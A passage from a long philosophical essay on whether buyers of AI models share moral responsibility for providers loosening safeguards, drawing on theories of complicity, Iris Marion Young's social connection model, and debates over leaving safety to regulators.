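The pause may still be consistent with what Altman wrote. John Stuart Mill's version of the principle lets society restrain adults only to prevent harm to others. Altman's wording excludes "causing harm" in general, which could include a user's own emotional dependence. That would justify delaying a launch for research, but also much of the paternalism he rejects.

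Providers can also argue that a company without customers can't make AI safer. Customers who leave a careful provider may go to a careless one, and the careful provider loses revenue for safety research and some of its influence over industry standards. The strength of this argument depends on how many customers would leave and how much revenue and influence the provider would lose.

Suppose a careful provider has 60 million users and a careless one has 40 million. Each year the careful provider's model harms 8 people per million users with a certain safeguard and 10 without it, while the careless provider's model harms 30. If the careful provider drops the safeguard and keeps all its users, the two models together harm 1,800 people. If it keeps the safeguard and nobody leaves, they harm 1,680. Each million users who switch to the careless provider add 22 to that total, so keeping the safeguard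 harms fewer people unless more than about 5.5 million of the careful provider's users, or 9%, switch because of it.

A provider that uses this argument should therefore say how many customers it expects to lose and where they would go. The argument is weak for OpenAI's adult mode, because ChatGPT's share of visits held up without it. The argument also gets weaker each time it is used, because each safeguard the careful provider drops makes its model more like its rival's, so keeping its customers prevents less harm.

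## Is asking for an exception worse than adding to demand?

A provider that harms people by giving customers what they want is to blame, but its customers may be complicit. In the example of the bartender and the man holding car keys, a friend who talks the bartender into pouring another drink is more involved than a regular whose spending keeps the bar open. Similarly, some AI buyers ask a provider to remove a particular safeguard, while others buy the model they like best and leave the provider to draw conclusions from its sales.

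In philosophy, complicity means responsibility for contributing to someone else's wrong. Philosophical work on buyers' complicity is mostly about other goods. Martin's *Consumer Complicity in Factory Farming* (2014) is about meat, and Brock's *Consumer Complicity and Labor Exploitation* is about phones and clothes. Exploiting workers is wrong in itself, but loosening a safeguard may be harmless or even good, as when a provider stops blocking students' biology questions. A buyer can be complicit only if the provider is wrong to loosen the safeguard or someone later uses the model to do wrong.

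### Joining in and helping from outside

*Complicity* (Kutz, 2000) opens with a list of ways ordinary people are connected to harm, the first of which is buying a table made of wood from a ruined rainforest. Such harms involve so many people that no single person seems to make a difference. In the chapter *Moral Accountability and Collective Action*, Kutz warns that if people are accountable only for the effects they produce, nobody will be accountable for these harms.

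Kutz's main example is the bombing of Dresden in the Second World War. With hundreds of planes in the air, each pilot could say the city would have burned without him. Kutz replies that each pilot was accountable because he intentionally took part in a joint attack, whatever difference his own bombs made.

A company that works with a provider to design a model without safeguards takes part in a joint project in this sense, but someone who pays for a chatbot to fix spreadsheets does not, even if the payment rewards a careless provider. Anonymous demand for AI is more like air pollution than like the bombing. In a later chapter, *Problematic Accountability*, Kutz recognises that polluters harm others together without intending to act together, so he needs a different basis for holding them accountable.

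Lawford-Smith (2018), in *Does Purchasing Make Consumers Complicit in Global Labour Injustice?*, objects that Kutz's principle also makes a group accountable for whatever each member does on its behalf. In her example, a man bullies some picnickers into leaving a park so that his workmates can play rugby there. The workmates did not know he would do this, and it seems unfair to blame them. By the same reasoning, everyone who signed a petition to a provider would be accountable if one supporter threatened the provider's staff.

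In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) hold that a person is complicit only if they voluntarily do something that contributes to another's wrong, and know, or should know, both that it contributes and that the other's act is wrong. The person need not want the wrong to happen or join in. A householder who gives money to a Boy Scout troop, for example, contributes to its project without becoming a Scout.

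According to Lepora and Goodin, how much blame a complicit person deserves depends on how bad the wrong is, how responsible the person is for contributing, how large the contribution is, and how far the person shares the wrongdoer's purpose. A person who knew about the wrong deserves some blame for complicity even if they disapproved of it, while one who could not have known deserves none.

The size of a contribution depends partly on what Lepora and Goodin call its centrality. They consider all the ways the wrong might come about and add up the probabilities of those in which the contribution would be necessary. Suppose a provider is going to delete a clause from its usage policy. There is a 50% chance that it will do so because a ministry demands it, a 30% chance that it will be copying a competitor, and a 20% chance that its lawyers will decide the clause is unenforceable. The ministry's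 demand is necessary only in the first case, so its centrality is 50%.

This calculation uses what the buyer could reasonably expect when it acted, which weakens the excuse that the wrong would have happened anyway. If four marksmen shoot a man through the heart at once, each can truthfully say that the other three would have killed him. But when each man fired, the other guns might have jammed, so his shot could have decided whether the victim died.

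Lawford-Smith applies this account to people who buy clothes made in sweatshops and concludes that they are complicit. Shoppers as a group can't be the main wrongdoers, because they have no way to make decisions together. But an individual who knows about the conditions and buys anyway is overlooking an injustice, unless she has an excuse such as poverty, and some of her purchases will lead to new orders. Lawford-Smith makes an exception for the few very influential customers of a fashion house, who may be conspiring with it. The largest buyers of AI are more like these customers than like ordinary shoppers.

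### Four buyers compared

Consider four invented buyers:

- A ministry will sign a large contract only if the provider deletes its clause against mass surveillance, much as the Pentagon demanded of Anthropic.
- A bank asks a provider to switch off its violence filter for a small team that reads threats sent to bank staff.
- A firm buys the model with the best benchmark score, whose provider saved time by skimping on safeguards.
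- A subscriber is one of 6,000 people who sign a petition asking a provider to stop moving emotional conversations to a stricter model.

| Buyer | Causal contribution | Knowledge | Intention | Would it have happened anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | High | High, since it names the clause | Wants the clause gone, and perhaps the surveillance too | Probably not |
| Bank | High for its own account, low elsewhere | High, since it names the filter | Wants the filter off, but no violence | No |
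| Firm | Low, as one customer among many | Low, unless it checks safety results | Wants performance only | Almost certainly |
| Subscriber | Very low | Medium, since it may not know whom the switching protects | Wants the switching to stop | Almost certainly |

Adding up these ratings isn't enough, because they leave out how bad the result is. The bank rates nearly as high as the ministry, but the only result is that a few employees can analyse threatening letters. If that wrongs nobody, the bank isn't complicit in anything.

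The ministry may be more than complicit. If it uses the model to track peaceful protesters, it commits that wrong itself, and the provider is the accomplice. Lawford-Smith considers a similar reversal for sweatshops, in which companies are accomplices to the shoppers whose demand they meet, but rejects it because shoppers have no collective control. That objection doesn't apply to a ministry, which controls what it does.

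The firm's ignorance is only a partial excuse, because Lepora and Goodin also consider what a person should have found out. A large company that spends weeks comparing capabilities could spend an hour on a public safety comparison such as Gray Swan's tracker. It is less reasonable to expect this of a consumer choosing an app, or of anyone choosing before such comparisons existed.

Kutz would disagree most with Lepora and Goodin about the subscriber and the firm. The subscriber joins a common effort to remove a safeguard, so if the result is wrong, Kutz can hold each signer accountable for it, even though one signature changes almost nothing. The firm has joined no such effort, so his main account doesn't cover it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, both may be complicit, but only slightly, because each contributes so little.

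### Why asking seems worse

A buyer who asks for a safeguard's removal has to say which one, so it can hardly claim later that it didn't know about it. The provider knows what the buyer wants, and the buyer knows that the provider knows. Collins and de Haan argue in *Interconnected Blameworthiness* that people in a group that does harm can be to blame for more of what the others do when they share intentions, influence one another and have common knowledge. All of these may be present when a buyer negotiates an exception, whereas a firm that buys the top-scoring model may never have spoken to its provider.

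The buyer who asks also intends the removal, whereas the firm would be just as happy with a model that had the same score and stronger filters. English law long drew a similar line between encouraging a crime and assisting one. *Participating in Crime* (2007), a report by the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, gives the example of a burglary that the police prevent. Someone who had urged the burglar to commit it was guilty of an offence, but someone who had sold him a crowbar, knowing what it was for, was not.

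Parliament closed this gap with new offences that cover assistance as well as encouragement, according to the official notes to the *Serious Crime Act 2007*. But the law still treats a person who intends a crime differently from one who only believes it will happen, and foreseeing a result is not enough to prove intent.

The Law Commission also describes a shop assistant who sells a baseball bat to a man he believes will probably attack someone with it. Earlier cases suggested that the assistant would be guilty of the assault. The Commission thought this too harsh because he didn't intend the attack, and recommended convicting him of a lesser offence. It wanted to keep full liability for people who help or encourage a crime because they want it to happen, and considered the instigator the clearest case.

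American law is also lenient toward people who only buy. In *Abuelhawa v. United States* (2009), a man had twice arranged by phone to buy a gram of cocaine. Prosecutors charged him with "facilitating" the dealer's more serious crime in six phone calls, which raised his possible sentence from two years to 24. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected this, reasoning that a sale already requires a buyer ("No buyer, no sale"), so it would be odd to say that the buyer facilitates it.

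The ruling is weak support for excusing buyers morally. The court relied heavily on Congress's decision to punish drug buyers less than dealers, and no legislature has made a comparable decision about AI. *Legal versus Moral Complicity* (Mellema, 2011) argues that moral complicity covers more than legal complicity, except on a strictly consequentialist view. A buyer whom no court would convict may therefore still have done something wrong.

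Finally, a single request can be decisive, especially if it comes with a threat. Lepora and Goodin discuss a man named Sam who threatens to kill Jim's wife unless Jim kills another woman. Jim does the worse thing by killing the woman, but Sam is more to blame because he acts freely and Jim acts under duress. A ministry that threatens to ruin a provider takes on some extra blame for the same reason. But the provider has far more freedom than Jim, so it remains largely responsible if it gives up a safeguard to protect its revenue.

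### When a purchase does more harm

The argument from intention is weaker than it first appears, because a buyer can intend to remove a safeguard without intending the harm it prevents. One way to tell the difference is to imagine offering the buyer a safeguard that protects other people equally well but never interferes with legitimate work. The bank would accept it, but a ministry that wants to track protesters would refuse, because it wants to do what the safeguard prevents. A ministry worried only about delays in an emergency might accept a clause with a fast procedure for exceptions.

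The firm might reply that its single purchase makes no difference. Lawford-Smith, drawing on the philosopher Shelly Kagan, answers by calculating the purchase's expected effect. If a shop reorders shirts by the thousand, 999 of every 1,000 purchases change nothing, but one triggers an order for 1,000 shirts, so on average each purchase causes one shirt to be made. Similarly, suppose a provider will drop a filter if it loses enough customers to less careful competitors, and that dropping it would let an additional 300 dangerous requests succeed each year. If the firm has a 1 in 3,000 chance of tipping that decision, the expected effect of its choice is 0.1 additional successful requests a year. But if the provider isn't considering dropping the filter, the firm's chance of tipping the decision is close to zero. Lawford-Smith also accepts Julia Nefsky's objection that a purchase may be permissible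 if the chance of harm is small enough and the harm minor enough.

On these figures, the firm could easily do more harm than the bank, even though only the bank named a safeguard, wanted it gone and decided the matter alone. If the bank's unfiltered account has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being stolen each year, and the thief would then make 10 dangerous requests that the filter would have stopped, the expected effect is 0.01 requests a year, a tenth of the firm's.

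An exception, like a looser filter on Azure, leaves the safeguard in place for everyone else, and the provider can withdraw the exception if something goes wrong. Lepora and Goodin treat a contribution as more serious if it can't be undone, so being reversible counts in the exception's favour.

Asking also gives the provider a chance to refuse or to suggest something narrower. The banks that objected to Anthropic's stored logs got a system that kept the automated monitoring. If they had moved to a competitor with no monitoring instead of asking, they would have rewarded a provider with weaker protection.

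However, other banks may ask for the same narrow exception, and the provider may eventually find it cheaper to switch off the filter for the whole industry. If 500 banks each added 0.01 dangerous requests a year, the total would be 5, or fifty times the firm's expected effect. The first bank isn't responsible for all of that, since others might have asked anyway. But a prominent customer can foresee that others will cite its exception, so it has reason to ask for one that would still be safe if every competitor had it.

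### Requests that reduce harm

Sometimes a buyer does good by asking for a safeguard to be removed. Suppose a hospital's security engineer has fixed a flaw in the hospital's software and wants to test the fix by attacking it. The public version of a model refuses to write the attack, while criminals can use tools that don't refuse, so the engineer applies for vetted access.

Suppose tests like this would prevent one break-in at the hospital every two years, or 0.5 a year on average. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance each year that a thief will steal the engineer's login and use it to break into four other hospitals, which adds an average of 0.04 break-ins a year. The request would then prevent more than ten times as much harm as it risks. Yet the engineer names the safeguard, intends its removal for her account and is the decisive cause of its removal, just like a buyer whose request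 is plainly wrong.

These features show that she is closely responsible for the result, which increases her blame if it is bad and her credit if it is good. Asking for an exception is therefore worse than adding to demand only if the exception itself is wrong and the two do similar amounts of harm.

If the provider grants such access carefully, it does nothing wrong, and the engineer has no wrong to be complicit in. The case is harder if the provider checks applicants so poorly that it also admits criminals, because the engineer then supports a careless practice by joining and paying for the scheme. Lepora and Goodin hold that contributing to a wrong can still be right on balance, but that people should count the harm they contribute to even when their intentions are good. The engineer could therefore join the scheme to protect the hospital while pressing the provider to improve its checks.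 English law makes a similar allowance in the *Serious Crime Act 2007*, which provides a defence for encouragement or assistance that was reasonable in the circumstances.

A good purpose doesn't justify every request for an exception. If a more limited product such as Claude Security could check the repair, the engineer would have less reason to ask for the unrestricted model. She should also describe her work honestly and accept monitoring that can detect a stolen login. The bank could justify switching off the violence filter for the team that reads threats, but not for a public chatbot that has no need to discuss violence.

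A ministry can meet these conditions too. It can reasonably ask for a model that will discuss targets with an officer planning a lawful strike, but planning such strikes gives it no reason to demand that the provider delete the surveillance clause.

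## Whether buyers share responsibility for the market they sustain

A firm that simply buys the AI model with the best benchmark score is at most slightly complicit in what its provider does. But thousands of such firms together give providers a reason to neglect safeguards, and if none of them is much to blame, it is unclear who should act. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young examined a similar problem in the clothing trade in articles such as *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young, 2006) and in her book *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death.

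### The sweatshop problem

Young's shorter version of the article (2005) traces how the American retailer J.C. Penney got clothes from the Philippines. It bought from a US importer, which passed the specifications to a Philippine exporter. The exporter hired a contractor, who divided the work among small factories and people sewing at home. Workers in such factories are often as young as 13 or 14 and work 10- to 16-hour shifts in busy seasons. Their wages are often less than 6% of the retail price.

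Young thinks a factory owner who breaks labour law deserves punishment. This follows what she calls the liability model, which assigns responsibility to people whose voluntary and informed actions caused a harm. But the owner may be close to bankruptcy, and would lose orders to a cheaper rival by paying more. Punishing one owner doesn't remove that pressure, and Young expects two new factories to open for each one that closes.

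She therefore adds a second kind of responsibility, based on social connection. Everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process has a responsibility to help change it, even if they followed all the accepted rules. The table lists five differences between the two models.

| | Liability | Social connection |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible | Particular wrongdoers, which tends to clear everyone else | Everyone who takes part, as well as any wrongdoers |
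| What is wrong | A departure from normal conduct | Possibly normal conduct itself |
| Main concern | Punishing or repairing past harm | Preventing future harm |
| Each person's part | Traceable to what they did | Shared, because nobody can isolate it |
| How to meet the responsibility | Accept the penalty or pay compensation | Work with others to change the process |

A shopper can't meet this responsibility just by buying another brand. *Responsibility & Global Labor Justice* (Young, 2004) argues that one person's boycott has no effect on working conditions, although an organised boycott may. Institutions that buy in bulk can do more. In 2003, for example, Milwaukee's city council voted to buy staff clothing only from manufacturers that met several conditions on labour rights.

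People can't work on every injustice they are connected to, so Young offers four considerations for deciding how much each person should do. Risse's (2011) review of *Responsibility for Justice* and the Carnegie Council's summary of a talk by Young both describe them. Power is influence over the process that produces the injustice. Privilege means benefiting from that process and being able to change one's habits without much hardship. Interest is a stake in changing the process, and victims have the greatest stake. Collective ability is the capacity to mobilise others, often through a group one already belongs to.

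### What four AI buyers would owe

These considerations give different results for different AI buyers.

| Buyer | Power | Privilege | Interest in safer AI models | Collective ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Very high | High, with money and staff for its own tests | Mixed, since it wants few refusals but must protect the public | High, through other ministries and allies |
| Multinational company | High | High | Moderate, since unreliable agents hurt it but most outside harm doesn't | High, through trade associations |
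| Start-up | Low | Low, since a few lost customers could close it | Moderate, for the same reasons | Some, through developer groups |
| Subscriber | Very low | Moderate, since most refusals cost little | Moderate, as a user and a member of the public | Low alone, higher in a campaign |

The ministry bears the most responsibility. Before it buys, it could require every provider to report how often its models comply with dangerous requests and how often they refuse harmless ones. The Pentagon has shown that a ministry can put the same clause in every AI contract. If every contract required testing, a careful provider would not lose to one that skipped the tests. The ministry should also accept refusals of plainly unlawful orders, and it could press its government to publish the tests the government runs on new AI models.

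The multinational should ask its provider for the same two error rates and ask other large customers to join it. Suppose a provider will publish them only if customers who supply 10% of its revenue insist, and no customer supplies more than 1%. One company asking alone would achieve nothing, but ten of the largest asking together could succeed. A group like the one that negotiated with Anthropic over stored data could ask how many dangerous biology requests get past the narrower filter on Fable 5.

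Large companies can also afford more false alarms. Suppose a stricter AI model blocks four more harmless requests in every thousand, and each block wastes $3 of staff time. A multinational that makes a million requests a month would lose $12,000, or 0.024% of a $50 million monthly profit. A start-up that makes 50,000 requests a month would lose only $600, but that is 30% of a $2,000 monthly profit.

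The start-up therefore has less responsibility, though it will have more if it grows. It can check a public safety comparison before choosing between similar AI models. When a filter blocks its harmless work, it can send the provider the example instead of demanding that the provider remove the filter. It could also sign a joint request drafted by larger companies.

The subscriber can accept an occasional refusal and report dangerous answers with little effort. She could also find out whom a safeguard protects before signing a petition against it. She probably has more influence as a voter than as a customer, and polls already show wide support for safety rules. Young's book also addresses people as citizens. In a passage Risse quotes, it recommends "vocal criticism, organized contestation, a measure of indignation, and concerted public pressure".

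Experts also assign responsibility unequally. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists rated developers of general-purpose AI most responsible for addressing risks. They rated governments, regulators and standards bodies nearly as high, but gave users and affected people "moderate" ratings at most. This fits Young's emphasis on power, but the rating for users is a poor guide to a ministry's responsibility, because a ministry is also part of a government.

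### How well the account fits AI

Garment workers are identifiable people who are already suffering, while much of the harm from AI is uncertain. That difference alone doesn't rule out applying Young's account to AI, because Young defines structural injustice as a "systematic threat of domination or deprivation" that social processes create for large groups while giving others power or abundant resources. A threat is enough to meet this definition, just as a sweatshop with blocked exits wrongs its workers even if it never catches fire.

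It is harder to show that the threat from AI is unjust. If everyone ran the same risk for the same benefit, taking it might be foolish but not obviously unjust. The account fits best where one group benefits and another bears the risk. The women whose photographs Grok users altered are as identifiable as garment workers, and they gained nothing from the tool. If an AI model made an engineered pandemic more likely, a person who can't afford AI and lives far from a good hospital would also face more of the risk and get less of the benefit. A subscriber whose chatbot flatters her has a weaker claim to be a victim of injustice.

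Buyers may be among the victims, but they can still share responsibility, as Young holds that garment workers do. She argues that workers have the strongest interest in change and know their own conditions, which outside reformers often misjudge. This argument doesn't carry over to a future pandemic, because its victims are not yet known and can't describe what hasn't happened. People who test AI models have to supply the missing knowledge, so buyers should treat asking for test results as one of their main duties.

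AI buyers are also less sure what to campaign for than anti-sweatshop activists, who disagreed about tactics but could agree that workers needed shorter shifts and unblocked exits. A stricter AI model isn't always better, as biologists found when Fable 5 blocked their harmless questions. A buyer who demands more refusals without knowing what the AI model refuses could easily do harm. Under Young's account, buyers therefore have a firmer duty to demand evidence than restrictions.

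In another respect, Young's account is less necessary for AI than for the clothing trade. Nordstrom had over 50,000 contractors and subcontractors, while only a few companies make the leading AI models, so outsiders can often trace a decision to one of them. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), which applies Young's ideas to AI testing, uses the philosopher Maeve McKeown's distinction between avoidable and deliberate structural injustice. An injustice is avoidable if powerful agents could change it but fail to, and deliberate if they keep it going for their own gain. McKeown holds the powerful morally responsible in both cases. *The Benchmark Trap* classes the injustices in AI benchmarking as avoidable, and the same probably applies when providers and ministries could publish safety results but don't.

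In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) combines Young's ideas with those of the German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel. She argues that the spread of AI is making existing injustices worse, and that people share a responsibility to keep examining both AI and the rules for it in public discussion. For Buddeberg, responsibility includes being able to justify one's actions to the people they affect. This suggests that a company choosing an AI model should be able to justify its choice to a victim of misuse. It could hardly do so if it chose the model for scoring two points higher and never looked at the safety results.

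Young's account may be too narrow in limiting the responsibility to people who take part in a process. She rejects the view that everyone must reduce suffering wherever they can. But a retired virologist who has never used a chatbot may be better placed to test one than any subscriber, and it would be odd if having bought nothing gave her less reason to help.

### Whether it lets people off for the past

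Young's emphasis on the future seems to excuse people who did nothing when they should have acted. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in her foreword to *Responsibility for Justice* that people can deserve blame if they put off such a responsibility for too long. Barry and Ferracioli (2013), in *Young on Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, ask how Young would judge, twenty years later, those who had ignored her call to act. If she doesn't blame them, people have little incentive to act now, but if she does, she has moved much closer to the liability model.

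Suppose one multinational asks for safety results every year from 2027 to 2032, while an equally large competitor never does. If only the future counts, both owe the same in 2033, which can't be right. Young can avoid this result by separating how a responsibility arises from what happens when someone neglects it. A lifeguard who sleeps while someone drowns is to blame, even though he didn't cause the waves. Risse notes that Young allowed criticism of people who do too little. After six years of neglect, such criticism seems hard to distinguish from blame, so Young should probably accept Nussbaum's point.

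Barry and Ferracioli also think it is unfair to base responsibility on what people can afford, because some people have little to spare through their own fault. A start-up may be unable to pay for a stricter AI model because it promised its customers unrealistically low prices. Competitors that budgeted sensibly would then have to do more. Young's four considerations can't deal with such cases without some account of past choices.

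### Whether it is just liability under another name

Barry and Ferracioli doubt that Young needed a second model of responsibility. Two people whose fires merge and burn down a house are both liable, even if one fire would have been enough, so finding one person liable doesn't clear another. Liability can also mean having to pay to fix a problem, not just being blamed for it. On this view, liability requires consumers who help sustain an unjust trade to help reform it if they could find out what to do and do it without great sacrifice.

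Another critic, in *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War*, argues that Young found a new ground for responsibility but mistook it for a new type of responsibility. The critic also objects that her account plays down the American public's guilt for re-electing George W. Bush and so continuing the Iraq war.

Barry and Ferracioli seem to be right about the largest AI buyers. A ministry that makes a provider delete a clause has done something traceable, and calling it one participant among many would be too gentle. The two accounts differ more over the subscriber. Investigators can find both fires, but nobody can show that one person's $20 a month affected any safeguard, and the harm may never happen. Liability is therefore hard to establish. Young would still ask the subscriber to join others, but she would ask for so little that the practical difference is small.

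Young also thought blame was strategically unwise because it makes people defensive. Barry and Ferracioli reply that blaming companies such as Nike helped the anti-sweatshop movement to mobilise consumers. The ChatGPT boycott, which many users joined within days out of anger at OpenAI, gives them some support. But those users were blaming a provider, and Young was partly worried about how shoppers react when activists blame them.

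### Whether a duty shared by everyone binds anyone

Young wrote that reforming institutions is "everyone's task and no one's in particular". *The environmental impact of ICT* (2026) uses Pierre Peyretou's "inaction triangle" to describe how this can go wrong. Citizens can blame AI companies for doing too little about the climate, and the companies can answer that they only meet their customers' needs. When responsibility is shared, each party can wait for the others to start. Even so, in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026), 29.5% of participants thought that dealing with the risks should be a joint effort, while 11.6% said users should address some of the harms.

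Young replies that people must meet their responsibility but may choose how. Her four considerations imply that the most powerful should do the most. She also draws on the philosopher Robert Goodin, who argues that people may have to do more when others neglect their part. On this view, a multinational can't excuse itself by pointing out that its competitors don't ask for safety results either.

This reply works best where someone can check whether a buyer has acted. A multinational can write the request for error rates into its purchasing policy, and a ministry can put it in a contract, so employees, journalists or legislators can notice if the buyer drops it. Nobody can check on a subscriber this way, and she also buys clothes, phones and food, each with problems of its own. Young accepts that these demands can feel overwhelming but doesn't think that is a reason to reduce them. She does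 advise people to prioritize the gravest injustices and causes with a promising movement to join. A subscriber who spends her evenings campaigning for garment workers has probably done her share, even if she has never looked at an AI safety score.

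## Whether buyers may leave safety to regulators and providers

Individual subscribers and companies might say that AI safety is the job of regulators, who write the rules, and providers, who test the models, and that buyers can pick whichever chatbot they like. This excuse relies on what philosophers call the division of moral labour, in which institutions keep a society fair and safe so that people can pursue their own goals within the rules without working out the effects of everything they do.

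### Principles for institutions and for people

John Rawls made the idea influential with *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He applied his principles of justice to a society's main institutions, which he called its basic structure, and wrote that these principles "must not be confused with the principles which apply to individuals" (quoted in Halliday 2013, *Justice, Institutions, and Luck*).

Martin (2016), in *A non-ideal global basic structure*, finds two reasons in Rawls for making institutions, rather than individuals, responsible for overall fairness. The first is that many transactions that are fair one by one can still add up to an unfair result, and a rule requiring each person to prevent this would be hopelessly complicated. Laws and taxes can correct the overall result and leave people free. The second is that institutions affect people's prospects more than anything else in society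 does. Much of this carries over to AI. A hospital can't work out how its order will affect what a provider builds next, but a regulator can look at the whole market.

Thomas Nagel's version starts from a conflict within each person. People can see that everyone's life matters equally, but they care most about their own lives and families. If institutions meet the impartial demands, individuals can give more attention to the personal ones.

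All of this assumes that the institutions exist and work. Martin argues that where they are missing, justice can require people to set them up. The lack of a rule on AI therefore does not amount to permission.

Murphy (2012), in *Institutions and the Demands of Justice*, rejects the separation and holds that the fundamental principles for designing institutions also apply to people's conduct. If preventing harm is a reason for a regulator to demand test results, it is also a reason for a buyer to ask for them. Murphy's view still lets the buyer defer to a regulator who does the job better, so in practice it differs from Rawls's mainly when the regulator fails. *Rawlsian Institutionalism and Business Ethics* (2020) takes a similar position on companies, arguing that their effects on people's economic and social conditions are too important for justice to bind them only as parts of the basic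 structure.

### Friedman's manager and Heath's market failures

Friedman (1970), in *A Friedman doctrine*, argued that a corporate executive works for the owners and should usually make them as much money as possible while obeying the law and "ethical custom". An executive who spends more on reducing pollution than the law or the company's interests require is in effect taxing shareholders, customers or employees, though nobody elected him to do so. Friedman thought that people who demand such spending have failed to persuade a majority of their fellow citizens and want to get their way by "undemocratic procedures". He did not object to an individual owner spending his own money this way.

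In the earlier example of two AI models, choosing the riskier model A over model B left the buyer 4 better off and outsiders 15 worse off. Friedman's manager would buy A unless law or custom ruled it out, and shareholders who cared about outsiders could spend the extra 4 on them. But 4 is not enough to repair 15 in harm. Friedman's argument works for charity, where a shareholder's donation can do as much good as the company's. It is much weaker when the company can prevent harm for less than its shareholders would have to spend to repair it.

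The philosopher Joseph Heath also wants companies to compete hard, but he gives them more duties. *Between Market Failures and Justice Failures* (Blunden, 2021) explains that Heath thinks competition justifies the pursuit of profit because it produces many exchanges that benefit someone and hurt nobody. A company that profits by exploiting a market failure, for example by pushing costs onto outsiders, loses this justification. Heath's ten duties include minimising harm to outsiders, reducing the gap between what a company knows and what its customers know, and not opposing regulation that corrects market failures.

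Heath leaves inequality to the state, which can deal with it through taxes and welfare. But an AI model's danger to outsiders is an externality, and Heath expects companies to help prevent externalities. He also thinks the state should legislate against a market failure only if the gains exceed the cost of administering the law. Some harms will therefore always be too small or too awkward for the law to cover, and managers have to deal with them. A manager who followed Heath would probably buy model B.

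Jeffrey Moriarty, whom Blunden discusses, objects that Heath's official standard doesn't support duties like this one. That standard requires that a change hurt nobody, and switching from A to B leaves the buyer 4 worse off. Heath seems to need a looser standard, Kaldor-Hicks efficiency, which counts a change as an improvement if the winners could compensate the losers, even if they don't. Outsiders gain 15 from the switch, so they could compensate the buyer for the loss of 4 and still be 11 better off.

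Real markets also have many flaws at once, and economists have shown that correcting only one can make a market less efficient. If a careful company gives up model A and loses its customers to a rival that keeps it, outsiders may be no safer. Steinberg (2017), in *The Inapplicability of the Market-Failures Approach in a Non-Ideal World*, argues that Heath's approach doesn't apply to such markets. Endörfer and Larue, in *What’s the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that it demands too much in real markets if companies must achieve efficiency, and too little if they needn't. They add that even a perfectly competitive market can permit significant harms. These objections weaken Heath's derivation of the duty more than the duty itself, which also follows from the ordinary idea that people shouldn't endanger others for a small gain.

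### Whether buyers may impose their values

A buyer who demands more than the law requires may face the opposite complaint, that she is taking a decision away from voters. Waheed Hussain made this argument in *Is Ethical Consumerism an Impermissible Form of Vigilantism?* (2012). He was concerned with people who buy or boycott products in order to change how others behave. Some people have far more purchasing power than others, so they could use it to settle questions that citizens should decide as equals. Hussain allows such campaigns if they meet six conditions:

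- They leave everyone's basic liberties intact.
- They pursue a reasonable idea of the common good.
- The formal democratic process has not already dealt with the issue.
- The people running them decide in a representative and deliberative way.
- They produce standards and arguments that could become the basis of a law.
- They try to raise awareness and, if necessary, to get the issue onto the legislative agenda.

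The ChatGPT boycott of early 2026 meets some of these conditions. It didn't take away anyone's liberties, and it drew attention to surveillance and autonomous weapons. But people joined within days, with no process for hearing those who thought the Pentagon was right. If a group of companies asked providers to publish safety results, that would be easier to justify, because it would leave others to decide what the limits should be.

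Hussain's conditions don't apply to people who buy only on price and quality, because he thinks markets need such choices to produce their large benefits. In *The Morality of Price/Quality and Ethical Consumerism*, Fink and Schubert reply that a boycotter who broke the conditions could then become blameless just by ceasing to care about anyone else. They also point out that the benefits aren't guaranteed when a purchase harms outsiders, for example by polluting a community's drinking water. A similar concern applies when a company buys a poorly safeguarded AI model for its benchmark score. Hussain himself accepts that ordinary purchases have "an enormous impact on the course of social life", so ordinary buyers, like boycotters, change society without a vote.

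Hassoun argues in *Consumption and Social Change* that buyers' obligations depend on whether institutions are just. If they are, people may generally buy what they like within the rules. If they aren't, buyers face significant moral constraints, but within those constraints they may promote genuinely good change, even through a process that isn't democratic. MacDonald and Barry (2018), in *Ethical Consumerism*, also defend using purchases to change how others behave.

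Hassoun argues that buyers need more than a belief that a change is good. That standard is hard to meet with AI, since a campaign for stricter biology filters might delay a medicine without stopping any attack. Albertsen (2022), in *Democratic ethical consumption and social justice*, concedes that several of Hussain's conditions are too strict. He thinks, for example, that people should be free to campaign through their purchases even if parliament has already passed a law on the subject. But he suggests preferring a democratic decision when it would work at least as well as private action, or when nobody knows which would work better. Choosing the right cut-off for a filter is often such a case.

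Hassoun has proposed a label for drug companies that do the most for global health. Albertsen also worries that the label could unfairly burden people who need medicines. Similarly, a consumer campaign for stricter filters would mostly burden biologists and security engineers.

### When a buyer may defer

These arguments suggest that a buyer may leave safety to others if adequate rules exist, someone enforces them, the buyer doesn't lobby against them, and the buyer has no special knowledge of a danger.

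The EU comes closer than the United States to having adequate rules. Its AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. The United States has no comparable federal law, and buyers can't judge the White House's testing framework because it is unpublished. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, but largely leaves them to decide how safe their models should be. Neither the EU's law nor California's limits the share of dangerous requests that a model may answer, so buyers can't assume that a legal model is safe.

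Regulators have a short record of enforcement. The AI Act lets the European Commission fine these providers only from August 2026, generally by up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. A provider with a turnover of $10 billion could therefore be fined up to $300 million. If skipping safety work saved it $50 million, the maximum fine would deter it only if it thought the chance of having to pay was more than one in six. In the United States, export controls took Fable 5 off the market three days after its launch, which shows that the government can act quickly. But it acted against one company's models and did not enforce a published standard that applied to every provider.

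Some buyers have lobbied against the rules. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, signed an open letter asking the EU to pause the AI Act's main obligations for two years. They wanted simpler rules and time to prepare, which is not unreasonable. A badly designed rule can even make products less safe, as in the model by Laufer and colleagues. A company can show good faith by proposing another rule that would protect outsiders equally well. A company that only asks for delay can't also say that safety is the regulator's job.

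Most subscribers know no more about a model's dangers than regulators do. Large customers sometimes know more, because they run their own tests and see what thousands of agents do in daily use. Amazon's researchers, not a regulator, found the way around Fable 5's safeguards that led to the export controls. A regulator can't deal with a danger it hasn't heard of, so a company that discovers one should at least report it to the provider and, if it is serious, to the authorities.

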